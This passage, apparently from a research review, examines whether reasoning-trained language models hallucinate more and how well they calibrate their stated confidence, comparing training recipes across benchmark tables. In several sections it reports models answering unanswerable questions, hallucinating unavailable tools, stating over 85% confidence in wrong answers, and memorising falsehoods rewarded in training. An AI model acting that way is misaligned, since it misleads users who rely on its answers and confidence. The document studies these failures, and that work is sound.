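Yao and colleagues tested all of them on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an older and much easier trivia test. TriviaQA normally comes with a Wikipedia excerpt for each question, but they removed the excerpts to make the models rely on memory. The resulting set had 17,944 questions. Qwen3-32B graded the answers to both tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the counterpart and then for the reasoning model.

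| Recipe | Reasoning model | Counterpart | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and RL | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 (instruct) | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking on | Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B (instruct) | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-32B | GLM-4-32B-Base | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
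| | DeepMath-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| SFT only | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B (base) | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| | R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | LLaMA-3.1-8B (base) | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | R1-Distill-LLaMA-70B | LLaMA-3.3-70B (base) | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
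| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models with the full recipe improved on both tests. All three RL-only models got worse on TriviaQA, two of them drastically, and two got worse on SimpleQA. The SFT-only models had mixed results on the individual tests, but each model's average across the two fell by 0.4 to 9.6 points. Yao and colleagues concluded that the full recipe reduces hallucination and that leaving out either stage increases it.

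Some of the gains are small. GLM-4-Z1-32B's 0.6-point improvement on SimpleQA amounts to about 26 questions. The TriviaQA gains are 2 to 4 points on a test four times as large, so they are harder to attribute to chance.

### Loops, contradictions and uncertainty

Yao and colleagues then examined the wrong answers and identified two behaviours. In flaw repetition, the model repeats the same faulty reasoning in slightly different words. Asked what a character says in an episode of *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero invented a line about life being a game of fear, kept rephrasing it, and never produced a final answer. In think-answer mismatch, the final answer contradicts the chain of thought. Asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a distilled model settled on Freddie Keppard, the reference answer, in its chain of thought but then answered "Fred Hager".

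A grading model checked the wrong outputs of one model from each group for repetition and mismatch. On TriviaQA, it found repetition in 5.8% and mismatch in 1.0% of the wrong outputs from GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had the full recipe. The corresponding rates were 14.7% and 4.3% for DeepMath-Zero, and 17.9% and 1.7% for a distilled Qwen model.

These behaviours can't account for all of the lost accuracy. DeepMath-Zero got 65.6% of TriviaQA questions wrong, and at most 19% of those failures, or about 12% of all questions, involved either behaviour. Even if the model would otherwise have answered all of those questions correctly, about 8 of the 20 lost points would remain unexplained. An endless loop with no answer also lowers accuracy, but it isn't a hallucination.

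The calibration results followed the same grouping. Yao and colleagues measured confidence by agreement across ten samples per TriviaQA question. Compared with the base models, ECE fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, but rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero, from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B, and from 0.112 to 0.127 for the distilled Qwen 14B model. These results are weak evidence about recipes in general because this part of the study included only one full-recipe model and one RL-only model.

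A model with badly calibrated answers might still hold usable information about its uncertainty internally. To test this, the team trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes at each layer) at the last token of the question and predict whether it will answer correctly. The team reported that the probes did worse on RL-only and SFT-only models than on their counterparts, and better on full-recipe models. They inferred that the incomplete recipes destroy information about uncertainty.

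The published probe results don't support that inference. Nine of the ten reported probe accuracies match the same models' TriviaQA scores to the decimal. For example, the reported probe accuracy for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero is 15.5%, and the model also answered 15.5% of TriviaQA questions correctly. A probe that predicted "wrong" every time would have scored 84.5% on that model. The table seems to repeat the models' own accuracies, in which case it contains no information about their hidden states.

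A further analysis suggests that models don't forget more facts simply because training changes their parameters more. GLM-4-Z1-32B improved even though its parameters had moved furthest from those of its base model. DeepMath-Zero's parameters had moved nearly 300 times less on average, yet it lost 20 points on TriviaQA.

### What else differs between the groups

The study's title is about hallucination, but Yao and colleagues report only the share of correct answers, even though the grader used SimpleQA's three categories. By accuracy alone, o3 would look more reliable than o1 on PersonQA, despite its higher hallucination rate. DeepSeek-R1's 4.7-point gain on SimpleQA could come from recalling more facts or from guessing at questions that V3 declined. The collapse of MiMo-7B-RL-Zero could consist of false answers, refusals or unfinished loops, which would affect a user very differently.

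The groups also differ in the kind of counterpart used. Three of the four full-recipe models were compared with an instruction-tuned model, which the developer has already trained to follow requests, while all eight models in the other groups were compared with base models. This was partly unavoidable because some developers hadn't released the base model. The Qwen3-32B comparison uses one model with thinking switched on and off, so it doesn't compare two training recipes.

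The team could not compare Qwen3-32B with its own base model, which probably affected the results. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 7.8% on SimpleQA, higher than the much larger Qwen3-32B with thinking on (6.7%) or off (5.8%). A 32-billion-parameter base model would presumably score at least as high as the 14-billion-parameter one, so the missing comparison might well have shown a decline in a full-recipe model. The only full-recipe model the team did compare with a base model, GLM-4-Z1-32B, improved, though by less than a point on SimpleQA.

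Model size also matters. Among the RL-only models, the two with 7 billion parameters lost 30 and 20 points on TriviaQA, while the one with 32 billion lost fewer than 6. The distilled LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters lost 16 points, while the one with 70 billion gained 1. The full-recipe group has no models as small as 7 or 8 billion parameters, and its best performer, DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion.

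The training data also differ. DeepSeek-R1's second round of SFT included ordinary question answering, while DeepMath-Zero comes from a project built around a mathematics dataset. A model trained only on mathematics might get worse at answering trivia questions, whatever the order of its training stages. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control for data, training length or settings, and they call for stricter experiments.

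*DeepSeek-R1* reports results for R1-Zero and for each stage of R1's development. All of these models come from one project and share a base model, so comparing them avoids several of these differences.

| Correct answers | R1-Zero (RL only) | After first SFT | After first RL | After second SFT | R1 (after final RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 30.3% | 17.8% | 28.2% | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 66.4% | 58.8% | 64.2% | 66.9% | 63.7% |
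| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |

R1-Zero, which skipped SFT, did as well as R1 on SimpleQA and slightly better on the Chinese version, which suggests that skipping SFT doesn't damage factual recall. Within the R1 pipeline, the SimpleQA score was low after each round of SFT and rose with each round of reinforcement learning, first by 10 points and then by 5. On the Chinese version, however, the final round of reinforcement learning lowered the score by 3 points. DeepSeek doesn't give a result for the base model in this comparison, and it too reports only the share of correct answers, so some of the gains may reflect a greater willingness to answer.

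The recipe labels therefore predict much less than the grouping of twelve models suggests. Li and Ng also found that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after SFT, which conflicts with the study's conclusion. Hu and colleagues, whose survey shares two authors with the study, contrast the two findings and describe the question as debated.

### A stricter test

In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) survey 312 papers and company reports available by the end of August 2026. They propose a "matched joint adverse-effect test" for claims that better reasoning makes models less factually reliable. A comparison passes only if one specified change makes a model both better at reasoning and less reliable on facts.

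Let $\Delta R$ be the change in a measure of reasoning ability and $\Delta F$ the change in a measure of factual reliability, with higher being better for both. Before running the experiment, the researchers choose margins $\delta_R$ and $\delta_F$, the smallest gain and the smallest loss that they would consider meaningful. The adverse effect is present if

$$\Delta R > \delta_R \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta F < -\delta_F$$

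Both changes have to exceed their margins even after allowing for statistical uncertainty. Suppose both margins are 2 points, and training raises a mathematics score by 20 points, give or take 3, and lowers a factual score by 3 points, give or take 2. The best guess is that the training did harm, but the factual loss could be as small as 1 point, so the experiment wouldn't pass.

The comparison must also vary only the factor being tested. In a training experiment, both models must start from the same base and differ only in the training under study, and the same graders must score them on the same questions. An experiment on thinking time must keep the model and all other settings fixed. Researchers must also measure reasoning ability directly, since a long chain of thought or the label "reasoning model" doesn't establish it.

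Yu and colleagues examined 58 sources against these criteria, 34 from their own collection and 24 from additional searches, and none passed. They rejected the twelve-pair study because data, rewards and optimisation all varied together and because it had no separate measure of reasoning. Another paper had found more hallucinations in long answers from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B than in those from selected conventional models, but the models differed, and so did the amount of detail in their answers. A study of Qwen3's thinking mode kept the model fixed, but the prompts and sampling settings changed along with the mode. In that study, thinking turned some correct answers into wrong ones, but it turned more wrong answers into correct ones.

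All 58 sources failed the test, but as the survey notes, this leaves the trade-off unresolved and doesn't establish an absence of harm. The candidates that Yu and colleagues discuss in detail lacked a control or a measurement, so they couldn't have settled the matter whatever their results. A study that properly isolated reasoning training, measured both outcomes and found no loss of reliability would be evidence against a trade-off. No source passed even when the team dropped the requirements for margins and for reporting uncertainty, so demanding statistics weren't the obstacle.

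If the decline of the RL-only models in the twelve-pair study could be due to their data, their size or the models they were compared with, the improvement of the full-recipe models could be too. In that case, the study doesn't establish that incomplete recipes cause hallucination or that the full recipe fixes it.

### Experiments that come closer

Several teams have trained models from a common starting point, or compared checkpoints from a single training run, which removes many of the differences between published models. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions. They used SFT to train one copy to imitate correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, and reinforcement learning to train the other, with a reward for correct answers.

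| | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| HaluEval (hallucination) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The SFT copy gained a lot in mathematics and collapsed on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, which is the effect Yu and colleagues were looking for, but we can't tell whether SFT made the model's factual claims less reliable. HaluEval usually asks a model to judge, yes or no, whether a given text contains a hallucination. If Huan and colleagues used it that way, random guessing would score about 50%, and a score of 2.3% would mean that the model hardly ever replied in a form the scorer accepted. The model also did worse on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, so SFT on long solutions evidently disrupted how it responds to ordinary requests.

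The RL copy is more informative because it had no SFT, like the RL-only models that did badly on TriviaQA, yet it improved on all three measures. Reinforcement learning also changed the model much less. On instruction-following prompts, the divergence between the RL copy's token probabilities and the base model's was 0.019, compared with 0.283 for another copy trained to imitate short solutions.

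Reinforcement learning can improve recall directly. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three instruction-tuned models on factual questions, told them to answer without a chain of thought, and rewarded only correct answers. They removed any test question that asked about a fact in the training set. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 63.5% to 69.9% on TriviaQA and from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data was far less effective, and nothing helped on SimpleQA, where the models rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

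The gains came mainly from facts the models could already produce but seldom did. Given 256 attempts per question, the original models could usually reach the same answers. After training, one or two attempts often did as well as 16 or 32 had before.

Both this study and the twelve-pair study include a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained by reinforcement learning (RL), with opposite results. TriviaQA accuracy fell from 54.5% to 34.4% for DeepMath-Zero and rose from 49.4% to 59.9% for the model that Yang and colleagues trained on facts. The comparison is rough because the starting checkpoints and graders differed, but it suggests that the content of the RL training matters more than whether SFT came first. It provides little evidence about a trade-off between factual accuracy and reasoning, since Yang and colleagues didn't train or measure reasoning.

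Evidence from longer answers also suggests that factual accuracy can rise during RLVR. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares successive public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B Instruct, which went through SFT, then preference training, then RLVR. The RLVR checkpoint had a higher share of supported claims than the preference-trained one. However, the model is a general assistant and was not built for long reasoning.

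Results are less favourable when researchers measure whether a model declines to answer when it should. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, tested models immediately before and after a round of reinforcement learning on mathematics. They used AbstentionBench, which includes many questions with no proper answer, without hinting that the models could decline. The F1 score combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified.

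| Abstention F1 | Starting model | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 54.2 | 62.0 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.3 | 63.3 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.1 | 61.2 | 58.6 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 54.3 | 60.3 | 45.4 |

Reinforcement learning improved the models' mathematics and lowered their abstention scores at every size. This is the closest result so far to the joint effect, because only one stage of training separates the two measurements. However, the three Qwen losses are small and rest on one answer per question, and only the smallest model's score fell sharply. Failing to decline an unanswerable question is also a different error from getting a fact wrong.

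The conclusion again depends on which models are compared. The full recipe made all three Qwen models better at abstaining than their base models, but the reinforcement learning stage made them worse than they had been just before it. This loss was smaller when Li and colleagues first trained the models to judge which of two solutions was more trustworthy, shrinking to half a point or less for the Qwen models and to 4.9 points for LLaMA.

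These losses may be compatible with DeepSeek's gains. If reinforcement learning makes a model more willing to answer, the model will get more SimpleQA questions right and also answer more that it should have declined. DeepSeek didn't report abstentions by stage, so this is a guess.

Models show a similar loss of restraint when they use tools. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yin and colleagues gave models requests for which no suitable tool was available. Reinforcement learning for reasoning made the models more likely to hallucinate a tool, even when they were trained only on school mathematics problems. The intervention is close to what the matched test requires, but the experiment measured wrong actions rather than false statements of fact.

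Accuracy can also rise while a model learns particular falsehoods. An outcome reward reinforces not only the correct answer but also any false statements made on the way to it. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models by GRPO on factual questions. They extracted false statements from rewarded responses, turned each into a multiple-choice question, and checked how often the model chose the falsehood before and after the update.

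The models' recall of these falsehoods rose by 4.83 points on average, against 0.17 points for falsehoods they had produced on questions outside the training set. The increase was just as large for statements that a model had retracted later in its reasoning as for those it hadn't. The models also became less likely to abstain when asked about the rewarded falsehoods. A study that reported only accuracy would have missed this effect, because accuracy on unseen TriviaQA questions rose by about 3 points after two passes through the data. However, choosing a falsehood from a list doesn't mean that a model would produce it unprompted, and Atmakuru and Goyal didn't test whether reasoning improved.

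Yu and colleagues describe an experiment, not yet done, that would test the claim that rewards favour answering over abstaining. Researchers would randomly assign different rewards to copies of one base model and keep the data, computing budget and optimisation the same. They would repeat the training with several random seeds, then measure hallucination, useful answers and unnecessary refusals on the same questions.

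## Do reasoning models state their confidence more accurately?

Reasoning models often state their confidence more accurately, especially on problems they can work through step by step. For smaller models, the advantage disappears or reverses on obscure facts. Nearly all the evidence concerns verbalized confidence.

The most favourable results come from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025). It compares six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning counterparts: R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and QwQ with Qwen2.5-Instruct; GLM-Z1 with GLM-4; EXAONE-Deep with EXAONE-3.5; and Qwen3 in thinking mode with Qwen3 in non-thinking mode. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain factual questions, and the other four sets are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two difficult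 multiple-choice exams, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro.

The team gave all the models the same instructions to reason their way to an answer, assess their confidence in it, and then choose one of ten labelled levels, from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%). Three of the reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence, so the team inserted a sentence into their chains of thought to start the assessment.

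Yoon and colleagues reported that the reasoning model did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Their full results contain a fourth exception, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, so the correct count is 32. The main results for QwQ and for Qwen3 with thinking on are identical to the last digit on all six tests. This is presumably a copying error, so the comparison probably covers only five reasoning models. An additional experiment has separate figures for Qwen3, which also show better calibration with thinking on. When the model chose among the verbal labels without seeing the percentages, thinking reduced its ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA.

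The two factual tests are the most informative because reasoning barely changes accuracy on them. A model that is always 90% confident becomes better calibrated if it gets more answers right, so better calibration on a mathematics test may only mean that the model is better at mathematics. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen got 73% right with an ECE of 0.042, while Qwen2.5-Instruct got 72% right with an ECE of 0.129. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 was seven points less accurate than GLM-4 but still had the lower ECE, 0.209 against 0.246.

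Qwen2.5-Instruct chose one of the top two confidence levels for more than 80% of the TriviaQA questions. R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range, and above 60% its confidence closely matched its accuracy, but it seldom chose a level below 50%. On NonambigQA, where it got about half the answers wrong, its expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.195.

### What the chain of thought contributes

Yoon and colleagues attribute these gains to "slow thinking", by which they mean considering alternatives, checking and backtracking. They ran three experiments to test this.

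They first cut each chain of thought off at 0%, 10%, 20%, and so on of its length, and made the model give an answer and a confidence level at each point. On factual questions the answers hardly changed, so any change in calibration came mostly from the confidence. The reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as the chain went on. The only exception was Qwen3's ECE, which showed no clear trend. The ordinary models showed no consistent improvement, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

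For example, when asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500, R1-Distill-Qwen had the right answer, Cleisthenes, at every point in its reasoning. Its confidence rose when it added a supporting detail, fell when it brought up Pericles as another candidate, and rose again once it had ruled him out.

The second experiment removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning chains. GPT-4.1 did most of the editing, and R1-Distill-Qwen then gave its answer and confidence again based on the edited text.

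| Removed from the chain | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Explicit assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 |
| Hedging phrases such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| The whole chain | 0.150 | 0.359 |

Removing the explicit assessment of confidence made little difference. Without the hedging phrases, the model became more overconfident, but its AUROC improved, from 0.782 to 0.837 on TriviaQA. It chose almost only the 95% and 65% confidence levels, and its answers were usually right at 95% and usually wrong at 65%. Without the alternatives and backtracking, the model was about as badly calibrated as with no reasoning chain.

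In that last experiment, the edited chain kept only the material that supported the final answer, and in the example that Yoon and colleagues print, it also left out the hedging phrases. A model that reads a one-sided argument for its answer will naturally be confident in it. The experiment shows that signs of doubt in the chain influence the stated confidence, but it can't separate the benefit of exploring alternatives from the effect of visible hesitation.

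The last row of the table suggests that reasoning training doesn't improve a model's stated confidence unless the model writes out its reasoning. Without a reasoning chain, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.150, slightly worse than the 0.129 of Qwen2.5-Instruct with its usual short explanation.

In the third experiment, three ordinary models saw three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's slow thinking before each question. All three became better calibrated on both factual tests. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct's ECE fell from 0.135 to 0.091, and GLM-4's fell from 0.150 to 0.029. GLM-4's real gain is smaller, because the starting figures come from a two-step version of the prompt that suited it badly, and its ECE with the usual prompt was 0.084. Still, its ECE of 0.126 on NonambigQA was well below the 0.209 of GLM-Z1, its reasoning counterpart. Better-calibrated statements evidently don't require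 reinforcement learning, and three examples can produce much of the benefit. Forcing the reasoning models to continue past the end of their chains gave no reliable further gain, so more thinking doesn't automatically improve calibration.

### Predicting how long people will live

On most tests, researchers see only whether an answer was right, so they have to average over many questions to find out whether 70% confidence was appropriate. Michael and colleagues' preregistered study of eleven models included LifeEval, a test they devised in which the true probability is known for every answer.

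A LifeEval question gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The US Social Security Administration's life tables give $q_i$, the chance that someone of that sex who reaches age $i$ will die at that age. Let $S_i$ be the chance of surviving from the person's present age to age $i$. A guess of $k$ years with a margin of $r$ years then succeeds with probability

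$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i$$

Suppose the chance of dying is 35% at age 100, 37% at 101 and 39% at 102 (invented but realistic figures). A guess that someone who has reached 100 will die at 101, give or take a year, is right with probability 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.37 + 0.65 × 0.63 × 0.39, or about 75%. A model that states 90% confidence in this guess is overconfident by about 15 percentage points.

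Michael and colleagues classed five of the models as reasoning models and six as chat models. The two groups guessed about equally well. The reasoning models' guesses succeeded 54.2% of the time on average and the chat models' 52.8%, while the best possible guesses would have succeeded 56.8% of the time. But the chat models' average confidence was 66.5%, and the reasoning models' was 53.5%. Mean ECE was 0.150 for the chat models and 0.037 for the reasoning models, and even the worst reasoning model (0.063) had a lower ECE than the best chat model (0.085).

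The models were most overconfident on the hardest questions. With a margin of one year, the eleven models' confidence averaged 34.2%, while their true chance of success was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years they were underconfident, averaging 80.5% confidence when their true chance of success was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when a task becomes harder or easier. Accuracy therefore falls below confidence on hard tasks and rises above it on easy ones.

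Michael and colleagues measured the effect by regressing each model's overconfidence on question difficulty, which they defined as 1 minus the best achievable chance of success. A model whose guesses were near the best possible, but whose confidence never changed, would have a slope of about 1, because each added point of difficulty would add a point of overconfidence. A model that fully adjusted its confidence to the difficulty would have a slope of 0. The chat models averaged 0.73, and the oldest Claude model in the study, Claude Haiku 3, had a slope of 0.996, so difficulty had almost no effect on its confidence. The reasoning models averaged 0.17, and DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.05.

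Some models may have memorised the life tables, which complicates the comparison. A grading model found strong evidence that about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half of those from o3, used specific table values. Excluding all responses with any sign of the tables leaves at most 45 questions for each of these models. Their ECEs on those questions stayed low, between 0.029 and 0.050, but the samples are too small to prove much.

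The labels "reasoning" and "chat" are also doubtful. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the two Claude Sonnet models were labelled as reasoning models but got only 42% and 45% right, in the same range as most chat models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was labelled as a chat model but got 97%, like the three remaining models labelled as reasoning models. The Claude models probably ran without extended thinking, and Gemini Flash with it. If we move all three to the other group, the mean ECE on LifeEval becomes 0.046 with thinking and 0.129 without, a smaller but still large gap. Some of the chat models, including Llama 3.1 8B, are much smaller and older, which could account for part of the gap.

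### Small models and obscure facts

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, reached a less favourable conclusion about factual questions. They compared three kinds of model at two sizes: an ordinary Qwen2.5 chat model, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and a version of that distilled model that another developer had trained further with reinforcement learning. They also compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1. The models gave their confidence as a percentage on six tests covering mathematics, science, general reasoning and facts. The table shows ECE on four of these tests. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and FreshQA covers facts that may have changed recently.

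| | Size | Chat model | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 14B | 0.760 | 0.342 | 0.222 |
| | 32B | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 14B | 0.469 | 0.244 | 0.225 |
| | 32B | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.174 |
| FreshQA (facts) | 14B | 0.436 | 0.523 | 0.514 |
| | 32B | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.442 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 14B | 0.625 | 0.719 | 0.705 |
| | 32B | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |

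On mathematics and science, both kinds of reasoning model were much better calibrated than the chat models. Much of this improvement came from higher accuracy, which rose from 10% to 66% on AIME for the 32B model after SFT. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence was about 85% before SFT and 90% after. In that case, the distilled model was slightly more confident than the chat model, and its ECE was lower only because it was right much more often. Its confidence also became better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with AUROC rising from 0.695 to 0.813.

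On factual questions, the distilled models were more overconfident than the chat models. They also answered many questions that the chat models declined. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, the 32B chat model declined 2,492 questions and the distilled model declined 76. Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only for the questions a model attempted, so attempting harder questions may have raised the distilled models' ECE. This doesn't fully explain the gap, because SFT still came with a higher ECE on questions that all the models of a given size attempted (0.692 against 0.598 at 14B and 0.640 against 0.591 at 32B).

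The distilled models started from base models, not from the chat models in the table, so the first step compares separately trained models. The step from SFT to reinforcement learning compares the same model before and after training, and ECE fell in every row of the table and on the two tests left out of it. One developer used coding problems for the reinforcement learning and the other used mathematics, yet both models became a little less overconfident about facts, without becoming more accurate on SimpleQA. This counts against the idea that rewarding correct answers always inflates stated confidence. Most of the harm on factual questions had occurred by the end of SFT.

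### The same two models, opposite results

Yoon and colleagues found that distillation improved calibration on factual questions, while Zeng and colleagues found that it worsened calibration. Both teams tested the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, so the disagreement isn't due to the choice of models. The teams used questions of different difficulty and asked for confidence in different ways. Yoon and colleagues also tried asking for a plain number, so we can examine these two differences separately. Each cell gives the chat model's result, then the reasoning model's.

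| Test | Form of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | labelled level | 72% → 73% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| TriviaQA | number | 72% → 72% | 0.195 → 0.184 | 0.735 → 0.806 |
| NonambigQA | labelled level | 52% → 49% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| NonambigQA | number | 52% → 48% | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
| FreshQA | number | 35% → 36% | 0.438 → 0.483 | 0.732 → 0.769 |
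| SimpleQA | number | 5% → 7% | 0.623 → 0.702 | 0.615 → 0.611 |

The reasoning models' advantage in ECE depends heavily on the format in which models state their confidence. When they gave a plain number, nearly all of the advantage disappeared, even on TriviaQA. For the GLM pair on NonambigQA, the advantage reversed: ECE was 0.306 for the reasoning model and 0.217 for the chat model. Choosing from a list of ten described levels seems to help reasoning models use the middle of the scale.

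In the rows where the models gave a numerical confidence, the reasoning model's relative ECE gets worse as the questions get harder. Because of the hard-easy effect, almost any model will look overconfident on a test where it gets 5% of the questions right.

The reasoning model had a higher AUROC than the chat model on every test except SimpleQA. This means it was better at giving higher confidence to its correct answers, even when it was more overconfident on average. Relabelling could correct the inflated confidence scores on those tests, but it would help little on SimpleQA, where neither model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well.

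*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports only minor differences between instruction-tuned and reasoning models on three sets of short factual questions, including TriviaQA. It suggests this is because such questions need little multi-step reasoning. This fits the results for plain numbers better than those for labelled levels.

### DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3

The most closely matched large models are DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model. Two teams compared them on twelve tests in total, and R1 had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) on eleven.

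| Test | Accuracy, V3 → R1 | ECE, V3 → R1 |
|---|---|---|
| *Zeng and colleagues* | | |
| AIME (mathematics) | 23% → 68% | 0.570 → 0.136 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 49% → 69% | 0.354 → 0.082 |
| SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) | 39% → 60% | 0.427 → 0.160 |
| LiveBench (reasoning) | 50% → 89% | 0.389 → 0.081 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 21% → 30% | 0.515 → 0.324 |
| FreshQA (facts) | 52% → 54% | 0.356 → 0.299 |
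| *Michael and colleagues* | | |
| LSAT (logic) | 35% → 95% | 0.32 → 0.05 |
| LifeEval | 53% → 54% | 0.12 → 0.03 |
| SAT (reading) | 95% → 94% | 0.24 → 0.10 |
| SciQ (science) | 97% → 98% | 0.11 → 0.04 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 83% → 85% | 0.10 → 0.11 |
| HaluEval (judging given answers) | fixed | 0.15 → 0.11 |

On five of these tests the two models' accuracy differed by at most two points, so better answers can't explain much of the difference in calibration. R1 was better calibrated on four of the five. The exception was BoolQ, a set of true-or-false trivia questions that mostly test recall.

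Better calibration sometimes meant higher confidence. On the SAT reading questions, V3 was right 95% of the time but its average confidence was only 73%, while R1's was 87%. Another reasoning model, o3, has a reputation for overconfidence but was underconfident on these questions, with 76% confidence and 98% accuracy.

The improvement on SimpleQA is harder to interpret. On the questions both models attempted, accuracy rose from 27.5% for V3 to 34.6% for R1, and ECE fell from 0.496 to 0.317. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, R1's average confidence was about 11 points lower than V3's. But AUROC across the whole test barely changed, from 0.695 to 0.705. R1 seems to state lower confidence in general without being much better at identifying which of its answers are wrong.

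On LifeEval, a model that roughly knows how ages at death are distributed can work out that a one-year margin is narrow and that a 20-year margin covers most of the possibilities. It can't work out the answer to a typical SimpleQA question, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, in the same way. If it doesn't remember the answer, the best it can do is notice that, but a chain of thought that produces plausible candidates may make a guess seem better supported.

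R1's advantage on SimpleQA also depended on the prompt. When Zeng and colleagues told the model to reflect on its solution and then asked for its confidence in a second turn, R1's ECE rose from 0.324 to 0.551, worse than V3's 0.500.

### Confident when wrong

Several other studies found severe overconfidence in reasoning models but did not test comparable non-reasoning models. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five sets of questions, with four prompts for each. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. They were well calibrated on two older tests, where they answered over 90% of questions correctly, and poorly calibrated on SimpleQA, where none reached 40%.

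For each model, Mei and colleagues calculated the correlation between accuracy and ECE across the five sets. It ranged from −0.69 for Claude to −1 for Gemini. A model that stated 90% confidence for everything would have a correlation of exactly −1 on tests where it scored below 90%, because its ECE would be 90% minus its accuracy. Gemini's confidence therefore hardly changed with difficulty, an extreme form of the hard-easy effect. Five points per model is very little data, but the pattern agrees with the results from LifeEval. The study shows that reasoning training had not eliminated overconfidence, but it included no ordinary models, so it can't show whether the training had reduced overconfidence or made it worse.

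Mei and colleagues also gave each chain of thought to a fresh copy of the same model and asked how likely the answer was to be right. When the request was worded neutrally, average ECE on SimpleQA got worse, much as R1's did when Zeng and colleagues asked it to reflect. When the prompt told the fresh copy to look for flaws, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, but Claude became more overconfident.

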